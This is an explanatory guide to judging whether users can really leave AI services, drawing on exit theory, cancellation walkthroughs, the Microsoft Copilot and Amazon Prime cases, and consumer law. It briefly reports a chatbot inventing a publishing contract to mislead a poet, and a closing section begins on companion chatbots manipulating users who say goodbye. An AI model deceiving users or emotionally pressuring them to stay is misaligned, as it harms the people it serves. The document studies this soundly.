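# How to tell whether users of AI services can really leave

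## What an exit option is and what makes it usable

An exit option is any way for a user to stop using an AI service or feature, replace it with another, or do the task without AI. These services include chatbots, AI features built into email programs and office software, and agents that carry out tasks for users. Using them is usually voluntary, as providers can correctly point out, but knowing this gives a user very little idea of what leaving would involve. Economists and political philosophers have argued since at least 1970 about what it takes to be able to leave a firm, a job or a religious community, and their work already covers much of what an evaluator of AI services needs.

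### Three ways out

The smallest exit is the opt-out, a choice to decline a feature or a use of one's data that otherwise applies automatically. For example, when an email program starts placing AI-written summaries above incoming messages, a user can opt out by turning them off and keep using the program. Opt-outs exist because of defaults, which determine what happens if the user does nothing. In this example, the default is to show the summaries.

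Switching providers is a bigger step. A student who cancels one chatbot subscription and buys a competitor's still has a chatbot, but has to start over or find a way to transfer the old conversations.

A user can also do the task without AI. For example, a bank customer who has been asking the bank's chatbot about a missing payment can phone a clerk instead, provided the bank still employs clerks to answer the phone. For a task users would do themselves, such as writing a letter, this option works only if they still can.

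A user may be able to use one exit but not others. An employee whose firm has chosen its office software cannot switch provider, though she may be able to turn off the AI features. Someone who objects to chatbots altogether gains nothing from a choice among six of them. "Users can leave" is therefore too vague to test unless we specify which users and which exit we mean.

### What an agent adds

An agentic AI service carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as buying, booking or sending mail, often with access to the user's accounts. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises recent research on assistants that plan and execute sequences of actions across several domains. That research lists dependence among the concerns these systems raise.

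Suppose a self-employed gardener gives such an agent access to her mailbox, calendar and invoicing software, and has it answer enquiries, book visits and chase late payers. The provider lets her cancel whenever she likes. Leaving a chatbot might mean closing one account, but to leave the agent she also has to withdraw its permissions, which is known as revocation. She may have to do this separately in each account she connected, since ending the subscription does not necessarily end the agent's access to her mailbox. Some tasks may also be unfinished when she leaves, such as a visit offered to a customer who has yet to reply.

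Over a year, the agent has also stored context about her work, including which customers pay late, how she words a refusal and which days she keeps free. This context makes the agent more useful to her the longer she stays, and it may be the hardest thing to take with her. Portability is the ability to take data, settings and remembered context to another provider in a usable form. She might be able to take her old messages this way but not what the agent has learned from them. She must either delete whatever she cannot take or leave it behind, and what she leaves behind will include information about her customers as well as herself.

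### Exit and voice

The economist Albert O. Hirschman gave "exit" its technical sense in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The book examines how firms, organisations and states recover when the quality of what they do declines. Dissatisfied customers or members can exit, by no longer buying or by giving up their membership. Or they can use voice, which means trying to change the situation instead of escaping it, through anything from a private complaint to organised protest. Exit is impersonal, because customers can leave without explaining why and managers learn of the trouble from falling revenue. Voice takes more effort but gives managers more information.

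Exit and voice affect each other. A complaint has more force when the person making it could leave. Yet easy exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, and their complaints would have been the most effective. Hirschman described a lazy monopoly that welcomes the loss of its most demanding customers because it can then avoid improving. Loyalty, the third term in his title, is an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work.

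The gardener's ability to leave is therefore worth something even if she never uses it, because a provider that could lose her has a reason to read her complaint about a botched booking. If she can leave in theory but not in practice, and the provider knows this, it no longer has that reason.

Two terms from economics describe what might keep a user from leaving. A switching cost is everything a user loses or spends by changing provider: money, time, data, learned habits and relationships. Lock-in is a state in which switching costs keep users with a provider they would otherwise leave. A later section covers how to calculate switching costs. Hirschman was mainly interested in how departures affect organisations, and his scheme gives no standard for judging whether one person's exit option was good enough. Philosophers have worked on when it is fair to say that someone could have left.

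### When staying is not voluntary

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti attacked the libertarian view that giving people options is enough to make their choices voluntary. Her definition, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, is that a choice is non-voluntary, or forced, if and only if the person makes it because she has no objectively acceptable alternative. Freedom is separate from voluntariness, since a person is free to do something if nothing prevents her from doing it.

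*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two examples from Olsaretti that show the difference between being free to leave and staying voluntarily. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She wants to leave and nobody would stop her, but she stays because she would die on the way. She is free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives behind a fence that she could never get through, and she is content there. Although she is not free to leave, she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

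The standard for an acceptable alternative has to be objective, or anyone could make a choice non-voluntary by being fussy. Colburn imagines a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. On a subjective standard, the guest would be drinking it under compulsion. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) opens with an example at the other extreme, from the novel *Catch-22*. Milo Minderbinder, who runs the mess halls and says he detests coercion, raises the price of food until the men must either hand over their whole pay or starve.

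The first of Colburn's two amendments to Olsaretti's account concerns what people know about their options. A robber points a gun at Hilda, a bank manager, and she opens the safe because she believes he will kill her if she refuses. The gun is empty. Hilda had an acceptable alternative but did not know it, so by Olsaretti's definition she acted non-voluntarily. Grace, another manager, later faces the same robber. She thinks the gun is empty but opens the safe anyway because she dislikes her employers. This time the gun is loaded, so Grace had no acceptable alternative, yet she acted voluntarily. Because people act on what they believe their options are, Colburn concludes that promoting voluntary choice means informing people about their options as well as providing acceptable ones. A gardener who stays with her agent only because she wrongly believes that cancelling would destroy her livelihood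 is in Hilda's position.

The second amendment sets a high bar for "unacceptable". Only serious harm to the person's own well-being counts, which for Colburn includes the well-being of people she cares for as her own. It must be unreasonable to expect her to bear the loss, and an option is not unacceptable merely because another is much better. Colburn leaves out moral considerations because they would make too many actions count as forced. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond has no morally acceptable alternative to jumping in, but it would be odd to call the rescue forced. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepted the point about knowledge but held that the moral character of options should be allowed to matter. If the only competing service were wrong to use, that could count against the exit on Olsaretti's view but not on Colburn's.

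*Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022) argues that libertarians could accept her account of voluntary action without having to accept her conclusions about the free market, so an evaluator can use the account without taking a position on those conclusions.

By Colburn's standard, most people who put up with an irritating chatbot because switching is a nuisance are staying voluntarily, though the gardener might be an exception if she would lose the season's bookings by leaving. A poor exit therefore doesn't show that anyone is staying under compulsion. Voluntary staying doesn't show that the exit is sound either, because a user who loves the service may, like Wendy, never have noticed that the cancel button is broken.

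### A right to leave and the means to use it

The dispute closest to the evaluator's problem is about the right to leave a community. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas pictured a free society as a set of self-governing communities that tolerate one another, including those with illiberal customs. Individuals are protected by their right to leave. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, reads Kukathas as holding that this right is both necessary and sufficient to prevent oppression, and quotes his description of it as "nothing more or less than the right to repudiate authority". On this view, nobody may force a member to stay, but the community doesn't owe her any help, information or education.

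Kukathas gave the example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a village she has no wish to leave. In his view, as Baccarini and Perhat (2021) report in *Living According to Conscience*, Fatima is free because she may go if she chooses, even if she does not know that she can. He thought that demanding more would impose the ideal of the self-directed life on communities that do not share it. To the complaint that people may have to give up a lot to leave, he replied that every choice means giving something up. A worker whose employer raises her wage has more to lose by quitting, but it would be absurd to say that the employer has wronged her.

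Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher and a leading feminist critic of this position, argued for "realistic rights of exit", a phrase from the subtitle of *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In her view, girls and women in many groups have the formal right to leave but lack the capacities to use it, so they are not free to leave in practice and are not in an equal position with the men in their group. A narrow schooling can leave a person unfit for life anywhere else. Okin had also objected to treating acquiescence as evidence that a way of life is acceptable, since people may acquiesce because they have little power or because they learned from childhood to expect little.

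Baccarini and Perhat argue against Kukathas by changing his example. His Fatima is an easy case because she is content. Their Meliha hates her life and thinks her community's treatment of women is outrageous, but she has never learned that other communities exist. Nobody coerces her, yet she cannot leave. Even if she knew about other communities, she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived, she would lack the skills to live decently in the society outside. Baccarini and Perhat agree with Kukathas that leaving always involves some loss, but they object that the community's deliberate policies have made all of Meliha's prospects miserable.

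Fagan sorts the obstacles to leaving into three kinds. A community may prohibit what the person wants to do. It may permit it but attach a penalty, such as banishment. Or leaving may mean losing a part of who she is, an obstacle that Fagan thinks defenders of the right of exit overlook. His example is some abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. They have the same legal right to divorce as any other married woman, but Fagan asks "exit into what?" because their standing and sense of themselves depend on being married.

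Leaving an AI service differs from leaving a village, since few users grew up inside the service or would risk their lives by leaving it. Kukathas's case is also weaker here. He asked so little of communities mainly out of respect for the consciences of people who live by other values, and a company selling subscriptions has no comparable claim to be left alone. By his standard, the gardener is free to leave as long as the provider doesn't hold her by force, even if she has never found the cancellation page, which is too weak a standard for a consumer service. His remark about wages does still apply. A provider that keeps its customers by being good or cheap gives them more to lose by leaving but does them no wrong, so the fact that users would lose something by leaving doesn't by itself show that their exit option is inadequate.

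Okin's side of the dispute implies a different inspection, which starts with the people who would have to leave. The same exit may work for a confident user with a spare afternoon but not for someone who reads the language poorly or depends on a relative to manage the account. Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013). The collection in which that chapter appears makes the scope of the right to exit depend partly on the status of the person leaving and the society she would enter.

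### Five conditions for a live exit

These arguments yield five conditions for a live exit: its intended users know about it, can reach it, find it effective, can use it without losing too much, and end up with an acceptable alternative. A nominal exit exists formally but fails at least one of these conditions for many of its intended users. The later sections follow the order of this list, which is a working arrangement and not an established standard. None of the works cited above proposes it in this form.

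Knowledge comes first because the other conditions don't help without it. Hilda and Meliha both had options but didn't know enough to use them. Users of an AI service must know that the exit exists and roughly what it does. Kukathas would reject this condition, but he would then have to accept that Fatima has a usable exit.

An exit is reachable if the people it is meant for can find the procedure and complete it with the skills, devices and time they have. Outright prohibition, the first of Fagan's obstacles, is rare in consumer software, though an employer's or a school's rules may impose it. Obstruction is more likely. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, deceives or obstructs users to the provider's benefit, such as a cancellation link that leads through four screens of special offers before the cancel button.

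The philosophers mostly take for granted that exit is effective, as it is when someone walks out of a village. With software, clicking to leave is separate from actually leaving, and a user who has opted out of a data use may be unable to see whether it stopped. If exit is the repudiation of an authority, as Kukathas says, then the gardener has not exited while an agent is still reading their mail.

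An affordable exit is one whose switching costs its users can reasonably bear. Affordability has to be a matter of degree, for the reason Kukathas gave. The threshold at which costs become too high also needs to be lower than Colburn's, because if only ruinous costs made an exit unaffordable, nearly every exit from nearly every service would count as affordable. Where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement, and it should vary with what the service is for. Losing a week's work, for example, is a nuisance to a hobbyist but may be serious for a sole trader.

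An acceptable alternative answers Fagan's question and is Olsaretti's central requirement. Daisy lacks one because, although her gate is open, there is only desert behind it. Olsaretti's objective standard also helps evaluators, who can ask whether the alternative does the job adequately rather than whether users like it as much. By that standard, a user who has tried three competent rivals and dislikes their tone of voice still has an acceptable alternative, but a bank customer whose only alternative to the chatbot is a telephone line that nobody answers does not.

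All five conditions have to hold for the same person at the same time. If only experts know about an exit and only beginners can use it, it helps neither group.

### Whether there is a sixth

Ji's argument most directly challenges the completeness of such a list, because it concerns people who have plenty of options. It starts from a distinction the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit drew between ways of making big decisions, which change a person, are hard to undo, and leave her thinking about the life she didn't choose. Opting, in this sense, means confronting such a transition and making it one's own, which involves more than picking an option from a menu. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with conversion, in which coercion moves a person into a new outlook, and with drifting, in which she reaches a new life by small steps without recognising that she is committing herself.

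Ji argues that AI systems can preserve the outward marks of opting while they push people towards conversion or drift. When a person follows a system's ranking of careers or its recommended course of study, no one has forced her, and she may have had many alternatives on the screen. But the system has already settled which futures look realistic, on terms that she cannot examine. This weakens "meta-capacity", Ji's term for the socially supported ability to form, test, revise and contest possible futures when the outcome is deeply uncertain. Ji gives the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. Over some months a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract for him and named a place to meet and sign it. The chatbot had invented the appointment, but he prepared carefully for it, and a well-designed button for deleting his account would hardly have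 helped him.

There is a case for a sixth condition, that users keep the capacity to judge whether they want to leave. The gardener may have drifted into running her business through one company without ever deciding to, by connecting her mailbox in March and her invoicing in May, then letting the agent write to customers from June. If she then asks the agent whether she would be better off elsewhere, she is getting advice from the service she might leave. All five other conditions could hold throughout. Baccarini and Perhat likewise think that freedom of exit requires the capability to evaluate one's own situation, as well as the capability to leave.

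Even so, the case for adding it to the list is weak. Ji is writing about rare, life-shaping decisions that are hard to reverse, and cancelling a subscription is seldom one of them. The existing conditions also cover part of the worry already. Users do not know of alternatives that a system hides, and users who have lost the skill to do the task themselves have one fewer acceptable alternative. The rest of the worry concerns the user's judgement and how it was formed. An evaluator can ask people to leave and watch what happens, but no comparable trial would show whether a contented user's contentment is her own. Kukathas's warning applies here as well, since a sixth condition of this kind would let an evaluator declare an exit nominal because satisfied people had never reflected on using it.

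Ji's argument is more useful as a separate check on services that guide large decisions about education, employment, health or migration, and on any assistant that users ask whether they should keep using it. For such systems, Ji proposes that evaluators ask whether the system narrows or expands a person's capacity to compare alternatives, notice uncertainty, seek human support and change course later. A service could meet all five conditions and still narrow that capacity.

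## Listing the ways out and counting the steps

An outsider can test the first two conditions, knowledge and reach, without the provider's help, using a paid account and a screen recorder. The evaluator lists every exit option the service has, then follows each one from start to finish. The list comes first because evaluators who go straight to the "Cancel" button test only the exits they already knew about.

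### Taking the inventory

An AI service can have exits at five levels: a user may be able to turn off a single feature, such as AI-written summaries; refuse one use of her data, such as training new models on her conversations; move to a plan without AI; close her account; or take her work to another provider. People often want a smaller exit than the one offered. Someone who dislikes the assistant in his word processor usually wants to keep the word processor. If he can close his account but can't turn off the assistant, the provider has left out the exit he would use.

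For each exit, the evaluator notes what it stops, what happens by default and which users can take it. An option may be open to existing customers but not new ones, or to personal accounts but not to those an employer manages. The evaluator also notes where and when the provider tells users about the exit, because a renewal notice reaches people who are about to pay, while a help article reaches mainly people who already suspect the option exists. The evaluator dates each entry, since providers add and withdraw options. If a level has no exit, the evaluator keeps it on the list as an empty row.

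To make the list, the evaluator should check the price page, the terms, the renewal emails, the app store's subscription settings and every page of the cancellation process before the final confirmation, as well as the help pages, which are a poor basis on their own. User forums are also worth an hour.

The finished inventory records what the provider disclosed, but users may know much less. In a survey covered in a later section, about 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trains on their chats. An evaluator with the budget can ask a sample of users, before showing them anything, how they would get rid of a feature, and compare their answers with the inventory.

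### The plan behind the cancel button

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices from each subscriber's next renewal. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them, in effect, in two emails and a blog post, that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price without Copilot.

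The ACCC describes a typical subscriber who bought the Personal plan in April 2024 with automatic renewal. In January 2025 Microsoft emailed her about the AI features and the new price, and a week before her renewal date it emailed again with the amount it would charge unless she cancelled. To find the Classic plan, she had to open the subscriptions section of her account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. Someone who wanted to keep using Word had no reason to do that. The ACCC itself relied on reports from consumers who had come across the plan while cancelling.

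Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an Australian law firm's analysis of the case, adds some later options. From January 2025 subscribers could disable Copilot, and a Microsoft blog post that month mentioned both the Classic plans and another plan without Copilot, called Basic. An inventory for the Personal plan in early 2025 would therefore look roughly like this, leaving aside data use, which is not part of the dispute:

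| Level | Way out | If the subscriber did nothing | Where Microsoft mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Disable Copilot | Copilot stayed on | App settings |
| Plan | Switch to Classic at A$109, for a limited time | Renewal with Copilot at A$159 | The page after "Cancel subscription"; January blog post and support article |
| Plan | Switch to Basic | Renewal with Copilot at A$159 | January blog post |
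| Account | Cancel the subscription | Automatic renewal | Both emails |
| Provider | Move to other office software | Stay with Microsoft | Left to the subscriber |

Disabling Copilot removed the assistant but left the subscriber on the more expensive plan. On the option in the last row, the ACCC's chair said that there are few substitutes for the whole bundle and that many people would not cancel it lightly.

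Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologised to Australian subscribers. It conceded that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI and offered to refund the price difference to eligible subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of 2025. The refund offer needed testing too, because some links in the refund emails did not work. Office Watch, a website for users of Microsoft's office software, reported the problem, and Microsoft confirmed it.

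Microsoft has taken a harder line in court. It admits in its defence that neither the emails nor the October blog post mentioned Classic. But it describes Classic as a "retention offer", a static older product that it would eventually discontinue, and argues that such an offer belongs in the cancellation process. It also argues that people who subscribe to software are buying continual change, and that both emails pointed to ways of managing or cancelling the subscription. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with these arguments. Australian courts consider the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary reader, and a message that sets out someone's choices but omits a cheaper one may be a misleading half-truth. The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote in July 2026.

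Whatever the court decides, evaluators need an answer to the retention-offer argument. A live exit is one that its intended users know of. Microsoft says Classic was intended for people who had already started to cancel, and those people did see it. But if providers could choose the intended users this way, any hidden option would pass. Evaluators should instead count everyone the option would serve, which here means every subscriber who would have preferred to keep the old product at the old price. Classic failed the knowledge condition for that group as long as only the cancellation pages mentioned it, and a blog post probably did little to change that.

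Regulators in Italy and Britain are investigating how Microsoft added AI to its subscriptions. The Italian Competition Authority is examining whether Microsoft gave customers the information in fragments, without making the addition of AI services clear enough. *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* (Calatayud, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft said it would cooperate. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 27 July 2026. British subscribers moved to a plan with Copilot at renewal unless they acted, according to a briefing by the law firm TLT, *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions* (2026). *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99 a year and the Classic version £59.99.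 On its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA stresses that it has made no finding. It planned to gather evidence until December and give its next update by the end of the year.

### Finding the data opt-outs

Opt-outs from data uses can be harder to find than the cancel button, because users who never look for them may not notice they are missing. Sherman and Kraczon (2026), in *Good Luck Opting Out*, examined how 38 companies handle requests to stop selling or sharing personal data. They wrote the report for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. Twenty-one US states give consumers the right to make such requests, and most of them require a clear and easy way to make them.

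The review found eight manipulative patterns. Some companies offered no clear way to opt out, or did not clearly link to the form from their homepage or privacy policy. Some used page design to hide important information, and some used confusing or frightening language. Others made people submit several forms to opt out, or required them to log in or pay for a subscription first. Some preselected checkboxes, and some made deceptive statements about the opt-out and whether it had succeeded.

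EPIC campaigns for stricter privacy law and argues in its report that opt-outs cannot protect privacy well, however companies design them. That gives it a reason to look for faults, though anyone can check most of them by opening the same pages. The review covers the sale and sharing of data, so it doesn't estimate how often AI providers obstruct opt-outs from training. Its eight patterns still make a good checklist for that part of the inventory. The login requirement is especially important to check because it shuts out people who have no account but whose data the company holds. A later section describes a separate test for whether a company honours an opt-out after accepting it.

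### Walking each route

Once the list is complete, the evaluator tries each way out as a new user would, recording every screen, click and typed entry, and how many minutes each stage takes. The record also includes logins, identity checks, offers, surveys and compulsory phone calls, with the phone line's opening hours and waiting times. It gives the exact wording of warnings and of any final confirmation that the user has left.

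The evaluator then needs to record the sign-up steps in the same way, ideally when opening the account, since repeating the sign-up later may require a new email address and payment card. Both walkthroughs should start from comparable points and use the same device. A subscription bought through a phone's app store may need a separate walkthrough, because the user may have to cancel it through the store.

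An expert who knows the settings menu finds the shortest route, so her count is a minimum. Testers who have never seen the menu give a better idea of the usual effort. They should include people who are likely to have trouble with the design. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (Sheil, Acar and colleagues, 2024) cites a British survey in which people with mental health problems were three times as likely to avoid cancelling if they had to do it by phone. A compulsory call can make cancelling impossible for someone with a hearing impairment. The paper also cites a study of streaming services in which testers aged 50 to 59 had more difficulty unsubscribing than younger ones.

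Sheil and colleagues carried out such walks on popular news websites in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. They posed as five customers: one German, one Dutch, one English, one Texan and one Californian. As each customer, they subscribed to up to ten news sites in that customer's country and then went through the cancellation process. They also subscribed to the American sites as the European customers, to see whether the same publisher treated customers differently depending on where they lived. Texas and California allowed a similar comparison within one country, because California requires businesses that sell subscriptions online to let customers cancel online, while Texas had no specific law on subscriptions.

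The researchers used personas instead of asking publishers about their practices or collecting customers' stories, because they wanted to avoid inaccurate or biased accounts. They collected more than 100 screen recordings and the emails that publishers sent during or after cancellation. They found roach motels in every jurisdiction, to varying degrees. Several publishers made customers phone a representative or type in a phrase before they could cancel, and many did not adequately inform people about recurring charges when they signed up.

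Ten popular sites per country are too few to estimate how common these obstacles are among subscriptions in general, let alone among AI services. But the method would work for chatbots with little change. Researchers could use the same personas to subscribe to the same assistant from five places, and any differences would show which obstacles the provider removes when a law requires it.

A much quicker check can cover more services. Since July 2022 German law has required businesses that offer subscriptions online to provide a cancellation button. That year the Federation of German Consumer Organisations looked for one on about 840 websites, as Sheil and colleagues report. It found none on 349 of them, or about 42%. Another 65 sites hid the button, and 38 gave it an invalid label. Some sites may have done both, so between 414 and 452 sites, or about half, had a fault. The check measured how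 widely businesses ignored the rule in its first months, but not what happened to customers who pressed the button.

Software can check even more services. Mathur and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), ran an automated crawler over about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns. Their categories include "hard to cancel", but the crawler didn't buy anything, so it could not subscribe and then try to cancel. A sensible way to study cancellation is to use software to look for a cancel button on many services, then have people go through the full process on a smaller sample.

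### Six clicks out of Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery, video and other benefits. According to the FTC's complaint, joining took one or two clicks, but members who wanted to cancel online had to find a process known inside Amazon as "Iliad" and then go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The pages offered them discounts, the chance to turn off automatic renewal instead, and ways to abandon the cancellation.

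Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. It did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement requires Amazon to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and to disclose the terms clearly at sign-up. Amazon must also let members cancel by the same method they used to join, through a process that is not difficult, costly or time-consuming.

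These figures give a simple measure of how hard it is to leave compared with joining:

ratio = steps out ÷ steps in

Cancelling through the old American process took six clicks, so the ratio of clicks out to clicks in was 3 if joining took two clicks and 6 if it took one. After complaints from consumer organisations, Amazon agreed in July 2022 to let members in the EU and neighbouring countries cancel in two clicks, through a prominent button. If joining took the same one or two clicks there, the ratio fell to 1 or 2. Sheil and colleagues note that American members did not get this option until April 2023. Amazon ran both versions for about nine months, so at least four of the six American clicks cannot have been necessary for ending a membership. Comparing a provider's processes in different countries is an easy way to identify steps it could remove.

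### What a click count leaves out

A count of six clicks is right only if the member chose correctly each time. With fifteen options over four pages, she could easily choose one that kept her subscribed, and then either start again or wrongly believe that she had left. The count also omits the time she spent finding the first page. An evaluator should therefore report the number of options and the time taken as well as the clicks, and how many testers were still subscribed when they finished.

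Steps also differ greatly in difficulty, so the share of people who give up at each step is more informative than the number of steps. Suppose 5% of the remaining people give up at each click. Then 90% of those who wanted to leave get through two clicks, and 74% get through six. If a phone call that makes 30% give up replaces one of the six clicks, only 54% reach the end. These percentages are invented, but a provider could calculate the real ones from its logs, and an outside evaluator could estimate them by watching enough testers.

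Another weakness of the ratio as a target is that a provider can improve it by making sign-up harder. Adding four pointless screens to sign-up would have made Amazon's old cancellation process look much fairer without helping anyone leave. Both step counts should therefore appear next to the ratio.

The ratio can't be calculated for features that are on by default, because the number of steps in is zero. Microsoft added Copilot to Australian subscriptions without any action by the subscriber. Switching to the Classic plan took at least three actions: opening the subscriptions section, selecting "Cancel subscription" and choosing Classic on a later page. Three actions would have been reasonable if subscribers had known they led to the Classic plan. The problem was where Microsoft mentioned the plan, which shows up in the inventory but not in a count of clicks.

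### How much obstacles change what people choose

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how far dark patterns, such as extra screens, change people's choices. They told nearly 2,000 American adults taking a survey that they would receive an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then billed monthly. Participants could accept the plan or decline it, which amounted to opting out.

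One group saw two plain buttons, and 11.3% accepted. A second group faced mild dark patterns, starting with a screen that offered a recommended "accept" button and a vaguer button for other options. Anyone who chose the other options had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. In this group, 25.8% accepted. A third group faced the same obstacles and then more aggressive ones, including screens about identity theft that they could not skip for several seconds and a confusingly worded final question. In this group, 41.9% accepted, nearly four times the rate for plain buttons.

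The aggressive version made many participants angry, but the mild version more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an exit works. Participants with less education were also significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns, so a test that uses only confident, well-educated colleagues will tend to underestimate the problem.

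In a second, larger experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tactics. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well. Loaded language and claims about what other people were choosing had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance. In both experiments, a higher price no longer put people off once the interface used dark patterns.

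The exact percentages should not be applied to AI subscriptions. Participants were deciding about an unfamiliar product in the middle of a survey, whereas someone cancelling a chatbot has used it and paid for it, and may be more determined to leave or more easily tempted to stay. The comparison between tactics is more useful. Hidden information was among the strongest tactics, which is a good reason to put as much effort into listing the ways out as into counting the steps.

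### Which steps deserve to stay

Some steps in leaving a service are legitimate. Behavioural economists use the word "sludge" for friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want, such as needless forms and waiting. In *Sludge Audits* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that institutions regularly measure the friction they impose and remove whatever they cannot justify. He accepted that some friction is justified because it can prevent fraud, protect privacy or give people time to reconsider a reckless decision.

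After recording the steps for leaving an AI service, an evaluator can ask what each one is for. A password check before account deletion stops a stranger from erasing someone's work. A warning that deletion destroys all saved conversations is helpful if it is true and includes a link for downloading them. The same warning is a scare tactic if the user is only cancelling a paid subscription and her conversations will be kept. A survey about why she is leaving serves the provider, which is acceptable as long as she can skip it.

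Some screens are harder to classify. Microsoft offered the Classic plan on an extra page in the cancellation process, and for a while that page was the only place where subscribers would learn that the plan existed. Removing it would have shortened the process but hidden the plan. It would have been better to put the offer in the renewal emails, so that subscribers saw it before they decided whether to cancel.

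### What the law asks of cancellation

American federal law has no detailed rule on cancelling most online subscriptions. The FTC adopted one in 2024, known as "click to cancel", for sales in which a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to further charges. It would have required clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026), the court found that the FTC had skipped a legally required preliminary analysis. The court objected to the procedure, so the FTC remained free to try again.

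On 11 March 2026, the FTC asked for public comments on a possible new rule. Until it adopts one, the 1973 rule applies, which covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer declines. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, another law firm's analysis, points out that the request created no new duties and that the previous attempt took about five years. The FTC asked for figures similar to the results of a walk-through, including cancellation times by method and percentile. It also asked whether it is unfair or deceptive for sellers to offer discounts to customers who want to cancel, instead of promptly letting them go.

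The FTC can still use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, the law it used against Amazon. The act has been central to the agency's recent enforcement against negative option sales, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026). It requires online sellers to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, but it does not define how simple they must be. State laws, including California's, add their own requirements.

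The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract or switching traders as a factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive. Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required traders to provide an online withdrawal function when consumers have a right to withdraw from a contract made through a website or app. That right normally lasts 14 days, so the function does not help someone who wants to leave a chatbot after eight months. Germany's cancellation button covers that case because it applies to ongoing subscriptions. The Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interfaces on online platforms, a category that may not include chatbots. The European Commission's 2026 work programme listed a proposal for the last quarter of the year for a Digital Fairness Act, which would address dark patterns and subscriptions, among other things.

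British law will soon be more specific. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, traders will have to let consumers end a subscription in a straightforward way, without steps that are "not reasonably necessary". People who subscribed online must be able to cancel online and find the instructions where they are likely to look. Traders must also send reminders before certain renewal payments. After an online cancellation, they must confirm the end of the contract in writing within 24 hours, unless regulations set a different period.

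These duties are not yet in force. TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* reports that in August 2026 the government brought their start forward from spring 2027 to January. The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026*, which need Parliament's approval, set the start date as 1 January 2027 and apply only to contracts made after the new regime begins. For older contracts, regulators will still have to rely on general consumer law, which the CMA is using in the Microsoft case.

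Official guidance is expected to explain what "straightforward" means. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that an exit is more likely to count as straightforward if consumers can complete it quickly and without repeatedly contacting the trader. Traders may make a reasonable number of offers and ask for feedback, but may not require an answer. They also cannot rely on the customer's bank to provide the online exit, since stopping a direct debit does not count as one.

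Even the British rules cover only some of the exits in an inventory. They apply to contracts under which a consumer pays, so they do not cover leaving a free chatbot or turning off an AI feature while keeping the subscription. They would probably not help the self-employed gardener either, because she bought her agent for her business. An evaluator can still check whether each of these exits includes steps that are not reasonably necessary, even where no law requires the provider to remove them.

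## AI systems that discourage users from leaving

A chatbot can discourage users from leaving through what it says, even when the close button works, and counting clicks doesn't measure this. When a user writes that she has to go, the chatbot can act hurt, hint at something she hasn't heard yet, ask another question or ignore what she said. Most of the evidence comes from companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend, partner or confidant. The fullest study is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025).

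### Who says goodbye to a chatbot

A chatbot can respond to a goodbye only if the user says one. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. They also found one in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day.

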